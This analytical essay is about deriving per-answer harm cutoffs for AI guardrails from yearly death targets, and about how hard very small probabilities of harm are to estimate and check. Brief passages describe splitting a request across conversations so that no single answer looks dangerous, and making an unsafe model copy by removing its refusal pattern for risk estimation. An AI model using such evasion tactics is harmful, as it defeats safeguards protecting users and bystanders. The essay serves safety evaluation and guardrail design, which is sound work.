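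One study replayed 984 recorded runs for each of two language models and compared several rules for stopping the agent. A rule that limited the rate of harmful steps stayed within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many runs as it did with no protection (between 13% and 23%). Rules that limited the chance of harm in a whole run kept that chance below the chosen level on average. The comparison is imperfect because the rule for single steps also used less of the agent's history. Even with a limit on each run, the total risk can still grow with the number of runs, as it can under the American limits on rocket launches.

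### Answers that are dangerous only together

The rules in *TRACE* assume that each failure belongs to one reply, but some harm results only from a combination of replies. Suppose answers A and B are each harmless alone, but a person who has both has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death. A guardrail that assesses each answer without the other finds no risk in either. If it assesses each answer assuming the person already has the other, it counts the one in 1,000 risk twice, so the total is double the true risk.

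The errors go in the opposite direction when the answers are substitutes, meaning that either one alone creates the whole 1-in-1,000 risk and the other adds nothing. The table gives the sum of the two estimates for both cases.

| How the guardrail estimates *e* | Sum if both answers are needed | Sum if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 0 | 0.002 |
| Each with the other released | 0.002 | 0 |
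| Each in the order of release | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Actual expected deaths | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Estimating in order gives the correct total in both cases. The guardrail first compares the world where only A goes out with the world where neither answer does, then compares the world where both go out with the world where only A does. The second comparison starts where the first ended, so nothing is missed or counted twice. This works for any number of answers, and for log-odds as well as expected deaths.

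The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues could do something close to this. The Predictor keeps no memory, but the surrounding software can give it a history of past questions. However, their rule compares releasing A with withholding A, assuming the system treats later questions as usual. The Predictor must therefore forecast whether the system will release B. If it predicts release, A already has the full risk of one in 1,000. If it predicts that the guardrail will withhold B from anyone who has A, then A is harmless and the system can release it.

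Counting the risks in the order of the questions assigns the whole risk to the last answer. Someone who asks for A and then B is refused B, although someone who asked only for B would get an answer. Someone who asked for B first and then A would be refused A.

A guardrail that can't see the history has to be much stricter to be as safe as one that can. Yu and colleagues prove this for a case in which harmful and harmless histories look the same to the guardrail at the final step. Suppose 10% of the people who ask for B already have A and would cause harm, and the designer wants harm in no more than 1% of cases. Because the guardrail can't tell the two groups apart, it has to refuse B to at least 90% of the harmless people too.

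Software that keeps track of conversations can recover some of this information. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes harm as "frequently a trajectory property", meaning that it develops gradually and may not be visible in any single message. It proposes a detector that follows the whole conversation and works alongside checks on individual messages. On the paper's own test set, the best version caught every harmful conversation when set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, while a basic version caught 64%. Real conversations may be harder, and the paper notes that the detector's settings need to keep working when the conversations change.

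A single conversation doesn't include all the answers that can contribute to a harm. A person can ask for A in March and B in October, or two people can combine what they have learned. People who want to get around a guardrail can split a request so that no single answer looks dangerous. The complete record would include every answer to every user, and no guardrail could check a trillion earlier answers before releasing the next. A company therefore has to choose which earlier answers to include, and its estimate of the total risk will leave out any harm that depends on the others.

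### Errors that the estimates share

Suppose 100 million risky answers each cause 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ expected deaths, for a total of 8,200. If the Predictor's estimates are typically wrong by 50%, but independently of one another, the errors almost cancel, and the estimated total is typically wrong by only 0.005%, or less than one death. But if every estimate is half of what it should be, the estimated total is 4,100, and adding more answers doesn't make it more accurate.

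Shared errors are likely because one Predictor makes all the estimates from one body of data. If the data understate how often a drug interaction is fatal, every answer about that drug will look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing a conservative α to allow for estimation error, but this protects against a shared error only if the margin is larger than the error.

Dangerous Predictors can be far more common when errors are shared than when they are independent. To illustrate why dangerous Predictors should be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the one in 100 is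 illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. If a single misunderstanding, perhaps about how mania appears in text, causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share remains one in 100. Their appendix includes the caveat that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors are a common way for similarly accurate Predictors to differ.

Even independent errors in the risk estimates don't cancel out when the system uses those estimates to decide which answers to release. Suppose a million answers each have an actual *e* of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the cutoff is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. The system should withhold them all, but it underestimates *e* for 5% of them by enough to release them. The expected number of deaths from these 50,000 answers is 10, but the system's estimates for them add up to less than 4.1. The system withheld the answers whose *e* it overestimated, so those errors can't offset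 the underestimates.

The simulation from 2024 had a related problem. Its guardrail used the highest estimate of harm among the theories that the evidence made plausible. When it admitted many theories, it blocked almost everything. When it admitted only the most plausible ones, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm, even though it overestimated the risk of many safer actions. An estimator can therefore be cautious on average and still underestimate the risk of the answers that cause most of the deaths.

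### A fixed cutoff or a running budget

A company could keep a running total of *e* for the answers it has released and compare that total with a risk budget, such as 8,200 deaths a year, instead of calculating a cutoff once a year. Researchers in *differential privacy*, which limits how much the published results from a database can reveal about any one person, already keep similar totals of privacy loss. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes an odometer, which tracks the loss so far, from a filter, which stops answering when the loss would exceed a limit. Adding up the losses works for both, even when people choose each question after seeing the previous answers, as a chatbot's users do.

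A running budget protects against a wrong assumption about how many answers are risky. In the earlier example, a cutoff of 1.7 × 10⁻³ led to 82,000 expected deaths a year because ten times as many answers were risky as the company had assumed. If the company used the same cutoff with a yearly budget of 8,200 expected deaths, the budget would run out in early February.

The rule for an empty budget determines what happens next. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) describes a system that rejects any further query that could reduce privacy. A chatbot following the same rule would refuse to give any answer with a positive *e* until the following January. People could still get recipes, and answers that prevent more deaths than they cause. But they couldn't get an answer with a one in a trillion chance of killing somebody, although the system had released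 answers a billion times more dangerous earlier that year. Yu and colleagues stop the agent and hand control to a person or to an isolated test environment. That might work for a company's own agents, but in this example people would have to review about 2.7 million risky chatbot answers a day. In their tests, the rules also stopped almost every run at the lowest budgets.

The company could avoid running out by releasing the budget gradually. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this to limit the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. It adds an equal amount to the model's allowance with each piece of text, subtracts what the model uses, and carries the rest forward, so the total never exceeds the overall limit. A chatbot company could likewise release its budget at a rate of about 22 expected deaths a day, but in the example each day's allowance would be gone by half past two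 in the morning.

A better response would be to lower the cutoff as soon as the running total rises too fast. At a cutoff of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the budget would last the year, and the system would refuse the most dangerous answers instead of whichever came last. This is one form of the changing schedule for α that Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. It would correct for a mistaken traffic forecast, but not for an error shared by all the risk estimates. If every estimate were half the true risk, the running total would end the year within the limit even though 16,400 people had died.

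The company also has to decide whether life-saving answers add to the budget. The running total of privacy loss in *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* can go down as well as up. If a chatbot's first-aid answers saved 5,000 lives and the company counted them as credit, its other answers could cause 13,200 deaths without exceeding the budget. It's reasonable to subtract the benefit when the same person bears the risk, as with advice about a medicine. Otherwise the credit lets a company expose some people to more danger because it has helped others, which a yearly limit on each person's risk is partly meant to prevent.

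Resetting the budget can remove most of its protection. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple limited the privacy loss from each piece of data to 1 or 2 units, but allowed up to 16 units across four uses and renewed that budget every day. Over a year, the permitted loss could reach 5,840 units. A chatbot would have the same weakness if its yearly target were a one in a million risk of killing the user, but it allowed that much risk in each conversation. A person who had 500 conversations in a year could bear 500 times the yearly target.

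For harm to the person who asks, a separate yearly risk budget for each user would match the target most closely. A patient whose questions about drug doses each carry a one in 10 million risk would use up the budget after ten answers, and the system would have to refuse the eleventh or send the patient to a pharmacist. The company would have to keep records across each user's conversations, including sensitive health information, and it couldn't keep a reliable budget for anyone who uses the chatbot without an account.

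## Whether a yearly target should decide single answers

A company can calculate a per-answer cutoff from a yearly target, but that doesn't show that it should use one. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. Every person has a right to a limit on the risk of death that others impose on them.
2. All the AI answers released in a year are, together, one source of that risk.
3. A limit on a total also limits its parts.
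4. The system should therefore withhold any answer whose expected deaths exceed its part of the total.

All three premises are open to objection, and the claim about totals and parts is the weakest.

### The right to a limit

HSE calls the idea behind the right an *equity-based criterion*. In practice it usually becomes a maximum risk for everybody, whatever the benefits of the activity. Someone who accepts the right still has to choose the maximum. HSE's own maximum for the public is one in 10,000 a year, not one in a million. At one in 10,000, the worked example covering everyone alive would allow 820,000 deaths a year and an average of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per answer, a hundred times the earlier 8.2 × 10⁻⁹.

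A defender of the lower figure can reply that HSE derived its upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and that most British industries do much better. A regulator could decide that AI companies should do better too, and give people a right to a limit of one in a million. But the regulator would have to argue for this new right, because HSE's comparison with everyday risks explains why people don't worry about one in a million, not why two in a million would wrong them.

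### Answers as one source

One guardrail screens all of a company's AI answers, so a single error in it can affect millions of them. That justifies grouping one company's answers under a yearly limit on deaths more than it justifies grouping those of all companies. Treating a trillion answers on unrelated subjects as one source of danger may seem odd, since nobody limits the deaths that all the world's books may cause in a year, although some contain fatal mistakes and others explain how to make explosives. But books have no shared guardrail, because thousands of publishers decide separately what to print.

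### From the total to its parts

A uniform cutoff for each answer is only one way to stay within a yearly limit on deaths. A family with £500 a month for food can buy an expensive cake if they save on other items. Similarly, any set of answers whose expected deaths add up to no more than 8,200 stays within the total for everyone alive. The set could include a few fairly dangerous answers that people badly need and leave out many slightly dangerous ones that hardly anybody would miss.

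The total risk across a population still matters. HSE warns that this total can be unacceptable even when an activity exposes each person to a low average risk, as public reactions to railway disasters have shown. A uniform cutoff is also the simplest way to control the total, because the system only has to estimate harm. A rule that releases one answer and withholds another with the same risk needs a justification, and the obvious one is that the released answer is more useful.

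### Weighing benefit against harm

The main alternative to conversion is to compare each answer's benefit with its harm and release the answer if the benefit is greater. HSE calls this kind of test a *utility-based criterion*. It usually requires a price for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, and twice as much for deaths from cancer because it judged that people would pay extra to avoid those. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, not that anyone's life is worth £1 million.

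With an illustrative value of $10 million per life, an answer with 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths does about 8 cents' worth of harm:

8.2 × 10⁻⁹ × $10,000,000 = $0.082

At a cutoff of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, the harm from an answer comes to about 8 cents. Most people would pay that much for help mending a boiler or understanding a tenancy agreement, so a system with this cutoff would withhold many answers that do more good than harm. At the highest cutoff calculated earlier, 1.7 × 10⁻³, the system would release an answer whose harm comes to $17,000, even if the answer were worth nothing to anybody.

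If the number of risky questions doubles, a company that follows the yearly target has to lower its cutoff, so it may refuse somebody an answer in December that it would have given her in January. The answer is as useful and as dangerous as before, but more people are asking risky questions. The weighing rule doesn't depend on the number of risky questions, so under it she gets the answer in both months.

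HSE's discussion of electricity also shows why benefits matter. Electricity exposes people to a risk of death of about one in a million a year, but it saves many more lives than it takes by providing heat and light and powering life-support machines. A regulator who looked only at the deaths could prohibit something that makes people safer overall. The measure *e* already includes lives saved, but not other benefits such as pain relief, time saved or the pleasure of learning.

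### Objections to weighing

A test that only compares benefits with expected harm sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. Suppose releasing a set of answers is worth $100 to each of a million people but gives one man a one in 100 chance of being fatally poisoned. The benefits total $100 million, while the expected harm is $100,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The release passes the test, although the man gains nothing and faces a hundred times the risk that HSE would allow for a member of the public. The yearly target would prevent the release.

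Benefits are also hard to measure, and the company has a financial interest in overestimating them. HSE counters the same temptation by not excusing firms from precautions they can't afford, and by using a test of gross disproportion that biases the comparison towards safety. HSE sets no fixed size for this bias. If an AI company counted harm ten times over, an answer with 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths would have to be worth 82 cents instead of 8.

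It is also unclear how far a company should look for consequences. HSE doesn't expect a railway operator to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator can't predict or control passengers' choices. It leaves that question to the government. An AI company that estimates *e* has to answer a similar question about every refusal, since the person may go to a pharmacist, a careless website or another chatbot.

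### How the British framework combines the criteria

HSE bases its upper limits on equity and relies mostly on utility below them. In all three regions it also uses a *technology-based* criterion, which requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. Used alone, this criterion would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory, so HSE uses it to supplement the other two. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

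An AI company could copy this arrangement. It would set a firm limit on the yearly risk to any one person, probably higher than one in a million, and check the risk to the most exposed users and bystanders against it. Below that limit, it would weigh each answer's benefit against its harm, with a bias towards safety. Some precautions would apply to every answer. As in Britain, a yearly risk of one in a million would be a sign that further precautions are seldom worth much effort.

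### The best policy under a total limit

A regulator may still want to limit the total number of deaths. The system should then release the answers that do the most good within that limit. If an answer uses up *e* expected deaths of the limit and produces *b* dollars of benefit, apart from any lives it saves, the most useful measure is its benefit per expected death, *b* / *e*.

The system should release answers in order of *b* / *e*, starting with the highest, until it reaches the limit. To see why, suppose it releases some answers worth $2 million per expected death while withholding others worth $40 million. It could withhold enough of the first kind to save one expected death and use the saving to release answers of the second kind. Deaths would stay the same and benefits would rise by $38 million. Such exchanges stop being possible only when every released answer has a higher *b* / *e*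 than every withheld one. (This assumes that each answer is tiny compared with the total, so that the system can come very close to the limit.)

Suppose a system has an allowance of 10 expected deaths a year, and people ask for three kinds of risky answer:

| Kind of answer | Number a year | *e* | Deaths if all are released | Benefit per answer | Benefit per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
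| Treating severe pain at home | 10 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | $20 | $40 million |
| Climbing routes | 50 million | 10⁻⁷ | 5 | $2 | $20 million |
| Party stunts with fire | 100 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 | $0.10 | $2 million |

Releasing everything would cause 15 deaths. A uniform cutoff of 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduces this to 10, which is within the limit, by withholding the advice about pain, the most dangerous per answer. The released answers are worth $110 million. Ranking by benefit per expected death instead withholds the stunts and keeps the advice about pain and the climbing routes. This also results in 10 deaths, but the benefits are $300 million.

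If *k* is the lowest benefit per expected death that the system accepts, the rule is to release an answer when *b* / *e* is at least *k*, which is the same as

*e* ≤ *b* / *k*

Each answer's harm cutoff is therefore proportional to its benefit. In the example *k* is $20 million, so the cutoff is one in a million for the pain advice, one in 10 million for the climbing routes and one in 200 million for the stunts. A single harm cutoff is sure to be the best policy only if every answer has the same benefit. It might also work if more dangerous answers were usually less useful, but that doesn't seem true of medical questions.

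Without a total limit, *k* would be the value placed on preventing a death. At $10 million, the system would release the pain advice and the climbing routes, withhold the stunts and cause the same 10 deaths, so the limit changes nothing in this example. If the number of questions of each kind doubled, keeping *k* at $10 million would cause 20 deaths. To stay within 10, the system would have to raise *k* above $20 million and release only the pain advice. The number of questions therefore matters under this policy too, but only when the limit forces the system to withhold answers whose benefits exceed their harm.

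The ranking does not account for who bears the risk, so a company would still need the separate limit for each person. If the company measured benefits by what people would pay, the ranking would favour rich people's questions. People who want a dangerous answer could also exaggerate their need for it, for instance by claiming to be nurses. A uniform cutoff gives them less reason to lie about their purpose, though they could still lie about anything that affected the estimate of harm.

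### Why tiny risks can't be ignored

Any risk looks negligible when divided among enough answers. A company might skip the calculation for every answer with 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths because each one seems so safe, but a trillion such answers would be expected to cause 8,200 deaths.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) included ignoring very small chances among the common mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. In an earlier letter, Parfit (1981) allowed that it might be irrational to worry about an act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single accidental death. But he thought few people would call it irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and one in the second. He reasoned similarly that voting can be worthwhile even though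 one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, because a better government would benefit everybody in the country. The same arithmetic applies to a trillion acts that each carry a small risk of killing one person.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore acts with imperceptible effects on very many others, but found Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. One of them was that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. That dispute doesn't affect the risk of death from AI answers, because each death is as bad as any other and only its probability is small.

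Under the *de minimis* principle, people may ignore sufficiently small risks. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that it has no place in rational decisions. They begin with the difficulty of choosing a threshold, citing Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. Peterson proposed a vague threshold, which leaves borderline cases undecided but treats a risk of 10⁻¹² as clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even that risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. In an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of 10⁻¹² each would mean an expected 100 million deaths.

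Making the threshold depend on the context leads to a dilemma. Suppose a risk is almost certain to kill one person in a large population, and each small district decides separately whether to ignore its share. Every district finds its share negligible, so together they ignore a nearly certain death. The alternative is to judge the risk across the whole population and over time, but then a regulator considering a new chemical would have to predict its long-term effects and which other chemicals people will introduce. No one with limited time and information can do that.

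Conversion avoids the first half of the dilemma because it starts from the yearly total and works down to single answers. It doesn't avoid the second half, because the designer has to forecast the year's traffic and how risk is distributed among the answers. The possible distributions considered earlier gave cutoffs that differed by a factor of about 200,000.

Some writers defend a threshold because it saves effort, but Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that applying it properly saves none. Terje Aven and his colleague Seif disagreed and defended the de minimis principle as useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* For an AI company, the practical case is strongest when the threshold applies to a whole subject. If all the answers about spelling in a year cause less than one expected death, the company can reasonably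 skip the estimate for each answer, provided it checks the subject's total first and rechecks it from time to time.

Being undetectable is another possible reason to exempt deaths, but a bad one. With HSE's background risk of one in 100, about 82 million people would die each year in a population of 8.2 billion. An extra 8,200 deaths would raise that number by 0.01%, which nobody could see in the statistics. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which three equally dangerous substances each add half a percentage point to the chance of death. Investigators can identify the victims if the existing chance is almost zero. If it is 10%, the extra deaths are hidden by random variation, even though the substances are just as dangerous.

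They also object to any de minimis rule, which treats risks below a threshold as zero. If two playground paints are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer, the safer paint is the better choice, but the rule ranks them equally. A guardrail that only compares answers with a cutoff has the same fault. If the system can answer a question about cleaning products in two equally helpful ways, it should choose the safer answer even when both are far below the cutoff. A cutoff derived from a yearly target is better than a de minimis threshold in one respect, because the risk from every released answer still counts towards the yearly total.

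The same danger can also fall above or below a threshold depending on how it is described. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, discuss an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A house has a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, with a one in 20,000 chance for each of two types. With a threshold of one in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type on its own but not the combined risk. Similarly, a guardrail that estimated the risks of accidental and deliberate poisoning separately could clear an answer that it would withhold if it added them.

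Smith proposes deciding which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they are, not how improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a 20-minute bus ride takes an hour because the bus breaks down. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that abnormal outcomes can be both common and severe. Radon gas, for example, is most dangerous at abnormally high levels. The proposal would work badly for AI answers. Almost every death they caused would need a special explanation, such as a user misreading a dose, so a company could ignore nearly all of these deaths.

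Counting every tiny chance also causes problems. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone alive has 0.0082 expected deaths, a million times the average that the target allows. At $10 million per life, the answer would have to be worth $82,000 to justify that risk. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it "recklessness" to let large enough stakes outweigh any certainty. Under a reckless theory, someone should give up 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life. Ignoring very small chances avoids such conclusions. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that it also helps people who believe in absolute duties. An AI system with an absolute duty never to cause a death would have to refuse almost every question unless it could ignore small enough chances.

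### Single trips and lifetimes

Drivers who don't wear seat belts make a similar mistake about small risks. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) drew on research showing that people seldom protect themselves voluntarily against very unlikely threats, and that a danger's probability influences them more than its severity. The chance of injury on one trip may be too low to worry a driver, so they suggested that thinking about a lifetime of driving could make the danger seem larger and persuade more people to wear a belt.

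*Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a later article that quotes Slovic, puts the chance of dying on one car trip at about one in 4 million, but people make about 50,000 trips in their lives. About one person in 140 dies in a car accident, and one in three suffers an injury that disables them for at least a day. These rounded figures don't quite agree, since 50,000 trips at one in 4 million would give a lifetime risk of death of one in 80. Slovic and Norman Schwalm went on to make seat-belt advertisements that stressed the lifetime risks, and tested them on several hundred volunteers, who watched them and filled in questionnaires.

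At the yearly target, the average user's limit is a 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ risk of death per answer, about 1/200 of the risk of a car trip. Over 50 years, that user's total risk would be one in 20,000. A person who received 20,000 answers a year at the same average risk would have a total risk of one in 830 over the same period.

A driver who weighed costs and benefits correctly would wear a seat belt on each trip without considering lifetime risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the risk of death on one trip is equivalent to a loss of $2.50. If a belt halved that risk, five seconds of effort would gain $1.25 of safety. Over 50,000 trips, the driver would spend 69 hours and gain $62,500 of safety, which is the same ratio of benefit to effort. Weighing gives the same result for one trip as for 50,000, whereas a threshold can treat each trip as negligible and the lifetime as dangerous. This is a strong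 argument for weighing, but it assumes that people weigh tiny risks accurately, and the research on seat belts suggests that people tend to treat such risks as zero.

HSE has a safeguard against this kind of rounding. Where good practice requires a guard on a machine's moving parts, the guard must be in place whatever the estimated risk, even if someone uses the machine for only a minute. An AI company could adopt similar rules for certain subjects, such as always giving the number of a crisis line in a conversation about suicide or always refusing to help design a biological weapon. These rules would apply even when the guardrail's estimate of harm was very low, and would be most useful when that estimate was wrong.

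### Targets for releasing a model

A yearly target could instead apply to the decision to release a model. The company would estimate how many deaths the model would cause in a year with its safeguards working, and compare that with its share of the yearly limit. If its share was 164 deaths and the estimate was 300, it would have to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the model.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung gave an early account of this approach. They expected much of the danger from advanced AI to come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. They distinguished three kinds of limit:

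- A *compute threshold* concerns the amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure but says little about danger, so it serves mainly to pick out models for closer study.
- A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do.
- A *risk threshold* concerns the probability and severity of harm, which is the closest to a yearly target.

Companies can use risk thresholds directly, by comparing them with an estimate of the risk before each decision, or indirectly, by working out which capability would push the risk over the threshold and setting a capability threshold there. Koessler and her co-authors preferred the indirect use because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable. They wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and thought the thresholds could play a larger part if the estimates improved.

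A company that has fixed its risk limit in advance finds it harder to persuade itself later that a profitable model is safe enough, but the limit also gives it a reason to produce low risk estimates. Both points apply with more force to single answers, where outsiders could never review the estimates one by one.

A target for releasing a model doesn't determine which answers the guardrail should withhold. But the company could use the target to decide whether the whole deployment is safe enough, and rank answers within it by benefit per expected death. If the total risk exceeded the target, the company would raise *k* or improve the safeguards.

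*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the published frameworks of 12 developers and found none that stated its tolerance for risk as a combination of probability and severity. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. xAI came close, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it gave no probability. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent. Many thresholds depended on vague terms such as "meaningful uplift", and no developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. The assessment covered only published documents, so some companies may have stricter limits internally.

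In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds, from April 2025, describe capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but has no number. Anthropic had earlier postponed defining a cyber threshold, and the February 2026 version of its policy dropped the category.

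New laws in California and New York require developers to reduce catastrophic risks, which they define by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. These figures, like xAI's, cover only the severity of an event. An event that kills 100 people adds 0.02 expected deaths a year if its yearly probability is one in 5,000, and 10 if it is one in 10. So nobody can compare such a threshold with a yearly target until the company or the legislator adds a probability.

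## Estimating and checking very small probabilities of harm

A guardrail with a cutoff of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths should release an answer whose risk is 10⁻⁹ and withhold one whose risk is 10⁻⁷. The Predictor can output either number, but it is hard to know whether the number is right, or whether anyone could detect a 100-fold error.

### How many answers a check needs

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to put an upper limit on the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose each answer has the same chance, *p*, of causing a death. The chance that *n* answers cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3, so if *n* answers cause no deaths, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Showing with the same confidence that *p* is below a limit *L* takes about 3/*L* answers without a death.

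| Rate to rule out | Answers needed without a death | Time to release them at a trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 9 seconds |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 16 minutes |
| 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 370 million | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 26 hours |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 3 years |

A popular chatbot gives enough answers for most of these checks within about a day. But the company would also have to know what happened to everyone the answers could have harmed. If it found one death among them, it would need about 580 million answers, instead of the 370 million needed with no deaths, to show that the rate was below 8.2 × 10⁻⁹.

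It takes fewer answers to distinguish a risk of death of 10⁻⁷ per answer from one of 10⁻⁹ than to show that the risk is as low as 10⁻⁹. If each answer has a risk of 10⁻⁷, 30 million answers have a 95% chance of causing at least one death, compared with 3% if the risk is 10⁻⁹. Someone who followed 30 million answers that the Predictor had rated at 10⁻⁹ would therefore probably notice if the true risk were a hundred times higher.

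The check applies to the average of a group of answers, so it can't confirm the estimate for one particular answer, which the system may give only once. It also counts fatal events, not the deaths in each. Suppose one answer in a trillion leads to an epidemic that kills 8,200 people. The average is 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per answer, which equals the limit, but 370 million answers would almost certainly pass without an epidemic. Showing that such epidemics are rarer than one in a trillion answers would take three trillion answers.

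### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight-control program that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take an average of over a million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

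Engineers can try to shorten the test by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment with six programs. Removing bugs from one program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They estimated from the trend that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. An AI company that blocks each trick for getting round its guardrail has a similar difficulty, because the remaining tricks are the ones testers seldom find.

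Another approach combines several imperfect programs. If three teams write separate versions, and each version fails on one input in a million independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers can measure the individual failure rates and multiply them to estimate the much smaller joint rate. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Two guardrails trained on similar data would probably share mistakes as well.

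Butler and Finelli allowed that a full test is feasible in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely but engineers can test each one quickly. If a program gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, engineers could complete the test in 16 days. A chatbot resembles this case, because a company can generate hundreds of millions of answers without showing them to anybody. But Butler and Finelli added that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which for a chatbot means determining whether the answer would have led somebody to die.

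Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what an observer should believe after a program passes a test without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion, there is an even chance that the program will run for at least as long again before it fails. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer needs to have already seen a billion hours without failure. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

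A company's good record with earlier products adds little evidence that its next one will be safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company whose ten earlier models all met the yearly target would have an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it with the next.

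Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment could recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, and said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail once in 10 million demands, and a proposed newer British design only once in a billion.

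According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety integrity level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, either to relax the requirement to a level that engineers can test or to stop claiming that experiments have established the reliability figure.

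### Estimating how often a model gives harmful answers

Researchers can now estimate some rare behaviours of language models without waiting for them to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which showed how repeated questions eventually produce harmful answers, uses *importance sampling*. It works as follows:

1. The researchers make an unsafe copy of the model by partly removing the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. The copy gives harmful answers much more often.
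2. They ask the copy a question many times, and another model judges whether each answer is harmful.
3. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy, and average the weights over all the samples.

Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. In 500 attempts, it would probably give no harmful answers. If half of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times more likely to come from the copy than from the original, each counts as 1/5,000. The average over all 500 answers is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's rate.

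In tests on five small models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the researchers could compare it only with ordinary samples of 10,000 answers per question. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless answers rule out only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Some of the method's estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low for this comparison to check. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't apply it to most commercial chatbots without the company's help.

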